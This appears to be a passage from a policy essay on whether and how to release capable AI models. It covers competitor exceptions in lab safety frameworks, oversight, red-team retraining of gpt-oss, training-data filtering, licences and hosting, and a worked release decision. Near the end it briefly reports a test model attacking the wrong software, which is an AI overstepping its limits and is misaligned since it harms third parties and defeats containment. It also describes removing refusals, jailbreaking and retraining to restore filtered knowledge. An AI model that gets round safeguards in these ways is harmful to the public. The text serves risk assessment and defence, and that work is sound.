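Under these policies, a careless competitor can also change a developer's obligations more easily than a careful one can. A single competitor's release without safeguards can justify weaker safeguards at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic must delay to match its competitors only if all of them are careful, so one careless company removes that obligation. If one competitor adopts a much better precaution at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to do as well, but not necessarily a delay.

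In their defence, the companies argue that a precaution protects the public only if attackers can't go elsewhere. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Google DeepMind says that some precautions are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

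This defence has some merit. Precautions can be expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its most capable models adds about 20% to the computing they need. If criminals can get the same help from a competitor's unguarded model, that spending may protect nobody. But the defence only works for abilities the competitor's model actually has, and for people who can get hold of it. A competitor's release of a good hacking tool is a poor reason to relax a filter on biology. The defence is also a better argument for regulation than for an exception that each company applies to itself, and Anthropic recommends that outside bodies judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

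The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on dangerous AI, reported in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some had cited competitors as the reason. One of the index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The highest grade for any company's safety framework was a B-.

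### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews test results and recommends whether to release. The chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decision and also appoints the group's members. He can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. This can work well if the chief executive listens to the group, but everyone involved in a decision to relax safeguards because of a competitor would work for the company or sit on its board.

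Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer propose changes to its policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public's interest. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that company's policy, welcomes several of its changes but criticises the policy for still relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

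Outside assessors have recently gained more access to AI developers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would work on the company's premises to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. An outside assessor can check whether a model is as dangerous as the company believes. It could also check a claim that a competitor's safeguards are worse, if the competitor gave it access.

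### Testing a deliberately worsened model

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to test both the model itself and the modified versions other people could make from it.

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to measure how dangerous an attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, describes the work. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing, then tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to making biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

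They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both fields, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Even the worsened gpt-oss did less well than o3, and it was at most slightly better at biology than the open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. Three groups of outside experts had reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many but not all of their suggestions.

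The comparison with open-weight models is the best evidence of marginal risk, because attackers could already download those models and use them freely. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss to do harm but mostly compared it with other models as their developers had published them. Retraining those models too would probably have narrowed the gap, so if anything the test overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. The comparison with o3 shows that gpt-oss fell short of OpenAI's own threshold for serious danger, but not that publishing it was harmless, since criminals could use o3 only through a monitored service.

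The tests have other limits. Answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it, and attackers may later find better ways to retrain the model or better tools to connect it to. OpenAI also chose the tests itself and had an interest in the result. Because the result dates from August 2025, a team releasing a stronger model now could reuse the method but couldn't assume the same conclusion holds.

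A small team would have trouble using this method. OpenAI had the staff and computing power to retrain a large model well, but a weak attempt by a team with less of both would make the model look safer than it is. The retrained copy is also more dangerous than the original, so the team has to keep it secure and delete it after the tests.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer could instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a small trained classifier to select which of those to remove. Filtering took less than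 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. More importantly, they held up well when retrained to restore the dangerous knowledge, through as many as 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier defences, which developers add after training, had tended to fail within a few dozen steps of such retraining. To attempt it, an attacker would need to collect the text, understand which parts mattered and pay for the training.

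However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. An attacker who connects such a model to a search engine, or pastes in a technical paper, bypasses much of the protection. The models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of what the filter removed. Multiple-choice questions are also only a rough measure of the ability to make a weapon.

Filtering training data works better for some dangers than others. Facts about a particular pathogen appear in a limited number of documents, and most users would never miss them. Skill at finding software flaws grows out of skill at programming, so a developer could hardly remove it without making the model worse at programming. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would therefore have been little help to someone copying Mythos. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a team that has already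 trained its model on unfiltered data would need to start again. A team that distils another model may copy knowledge that the other model's developer never filtered out.

For a later developer that has not yet started training, though, leaving out the dangerous subject may be the easiest precaution. If the first lab has identified biology as the danger, the later developer can build a model that lacks knowledge of biology, for use by programmers or translators, and release it with fewer misgivings.

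### What Chinese developers have disclosed

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so it matters whether those companies run similar tests before they publish. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments that included safety testing. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a risk management framework that covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, much as the American policies do. Neither document shows what any company did before a given release.

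DeepSeek published some evidence about the safety of its R1 model in Nature in September 2025, after the weights had been public since January. It rated R1's safety as moderate, similar to that of an older OpenAI model, and said that safety improved greatly when the model was combined with DeepSeek's risk control system. That system runs alongside DeepSeek's own service, so people who download the weights get moderate safety at best.

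CAISI, the US government's testing centre, evaluated a later version of R1 that same month. It reported that, with a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI works for a government that wants American companies to win, but others can repeat the test. The test measured refusals, not how much the answers would help a criminal.

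The public evidence from 2025 therefore shows promises and some testing of refusals. It doesn't show that the leading Chinese developers routinely tried to build the most dangerous version of a model before publishing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They may have run such tests privately. A competitor that cites their releases as its baseline should test those models itself, because it can't assume the developers found them safe.

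### What a small developer can do

The Partnership on AI, which Salesforce consulted before releasing CTRL in 2019, has since published guidance that small developers can use. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends that researchers report the possible harmful consequences of their work in their papers, and that research leaders review them early in a project. Early review matters because a team that first discusses misuse the week before publication has already spent its money and promised results to its funders.

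*Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) varies its advice according to the model's capability and the developer's release plans. For models at or beyond the frontier, it recommends that developers begin with restricted access and consider open release only once they are confident in their precautions. This is sensible even for a tiny team that has matched a withheld model, because the guidance sorts models by capability, not by the size of the team that made them.

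Contacting the lab that withheld its model takes little effort, and it helped Leahy in 2019. A later team should ask what the lab found, how it tested the model and what would change its mind. The lab may refuse to answer or may try to protect its market, but if it refuses, the team at least knows it will have to rely on its own tests. The team should also consult people with no stake in either model, because a developer deciding alone has nobody to correct it if it overestimates the value of releasing.

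Outside testers may help a small team for free if the model is interesting enough. A government institute can run dangerous tests under secure conditions, and may already have tested the withheld model. A university specialist in the relevant harm can at least say whether the model's answers are correct, which programmers often can't judge. The team should decide in advance what result would stop the release, because otherwise it will be tempted to explain away a bad one.

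A team can also widen access gradually. OpenAI, a large company, did this with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported on 5 November 2026 that a few vetted customers would get the model first, followed over several weeks by all approved members of a programme for security work. OpenAI had already reported 304 critical findings about the Linux operating system to its maintainers, along with proposed patches, and Firefox's developers had begun releasing fixes for 81 serious flaws. A small team can likewise report flaws and help repair them before letting more people use the tool that found them.

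### Licences and hosting sites

Many developers attach conditions to the weights they publish. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) prohibit a list of harmful uses and require anyone who passes on a modified model to impose the same prohibitions. BigScience used one for BLOOM in 2022. Such a licence is a contract or a condition on copying, so in principle it can be enforced, unlike Salesforce's request to users of CTRL.

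Developers seldom enforce these conditions, and they often can't tell when someone has broken them. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the army, had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said this was unauthorised, but it could not take the weights back, and suing a Chinese military institute would have been futile.

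A licence still has some effect on companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, but these are also the users least likely to commit fraud. Restrictions can also deter legitimate users, such as a cautious hospital whose lawyers find the licence vague. A developer that counts a licence among its safeguards should therefore ask which users it would stop, since it would not stop an extortionist.

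Hosting sites have more practical power because most people download models from a few of them. Hugging Face lets a developer "gate" a model, so that people must identify themselves and, if the developer wishes, wait for approval. Gating is easy to set up, but it only works if the developer checks applicants, and even then one approved user can post the file elsewhere.

Sites that host models also remove them. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, published a model he had trained on posts from one of 4chan's most abusive forums. Hugging Face blocked further downloads within days, but people had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models that depict real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, after users had been downloading such models for more than two years. Both cases suggest that a host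 can reduce casual use, but it usually acts after publication and often after a public complaint. A developer should not publish a model it has doubts about in the hope that the host will correct the mistake.

### A worked decision

Suppose six engineers have trained a model that matches one a large lab withheld two months ago. The lab said its model could write working attacks on software that hospitals use, and it is waiting for the software's makers to finish fixing the vulnerabilities. The engineers have enough money to run a small monitored service. They can study the model privately, offer monitored access, publish the weights after six months, or publish them now.

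Developers first need to know whether their model has the dangerous ability. Scoring the same as the withheld model on general tests doesn't settle this. They should remove their model's refusals, connect it to the tools an attacker would use, and have a specialist try it on flaws that the software's makers have already fixed. Then they should ask the software's maintainers how many serious flaws remain unfixed.

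A developer can compare the choices by scoring each one over 24 months. Suppose open weights would bring honest users 6 units of benefit a month, but cause 20 units of harm a month until the hospital software is repaired and 3 a month afterwards. Monitored access would bring 4 units of benefit a month, because some people who need the model wouldn't get it, with 1 unit lost to harm and 1 to running expenses. Private study scores zero. If the repairs take six months, waiting and then publishing scores 18 × (6 − 3), or 54 units. Publishing now scores 6 × (6 − 20) + 54, or −30.

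| What the team learns | Private study | Monitored access | Weights after six months | Weights now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous and repairs will take six months | 0 | 48 | 54 | −30 |
| The model is dangerous and repairs have stalled | 0 | 48 | −252 | −336 |
| Repairs have stalled and the team can't run a safe service | 0 | Not available | −252 | −336 |
| The model lacks the dangerous ability | 0 | 72 | 108 | 144 |

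Each choice is best in one row. The numbers are invented, but no reasonable change to them would affect the result as much as which row the team is in, and the team can find that out. The engineers' general opinions about openness matter little to the result.

In the first row, the best plan is to offer monitored access for six months and then publish, which is worth 66 units. But the team should not promise a date, because if it commits today to publishing in six months and the repairs stall, it loses 252 units instead of gaining 54. Committing to a date beats monitored access alone only if the team is more than 98% sure that the repairs will be finished. It can avoid this risk by promising to publish when the maintainers report that most users have installed the patches, and to review the decision every two months until then.

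If a competitor published equally capable weights tomorrow, criminals and honest users would both have little use for the team's model, so publishing it would add much less harm and much less benefit. If both fell to a tenth, publishing now would score −3 in the first row instead of −30. It would still be the wrong decision, though a less important one. The team would have a better case for publishing if its model did something useful that the competitor's didn't, such as running on a hospital's own computers.

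The first lab's decision to withhold is evidence about which row of the table the team is in, so the table does not include it. The team should assume that its model is dangerous until its own tests, checked by someone outside the team, show otherwise.

Private study also has risks. Someone could steal the weights, and a model that can attack software may attack the wrong software during a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, starts its account of the company's precautions with containment during research, well before any release. A team that can't keep its test machines off the internet, or can't say who has copies of the weights, should fix that before it considers the other three choices. If it can't, it should delete the model.
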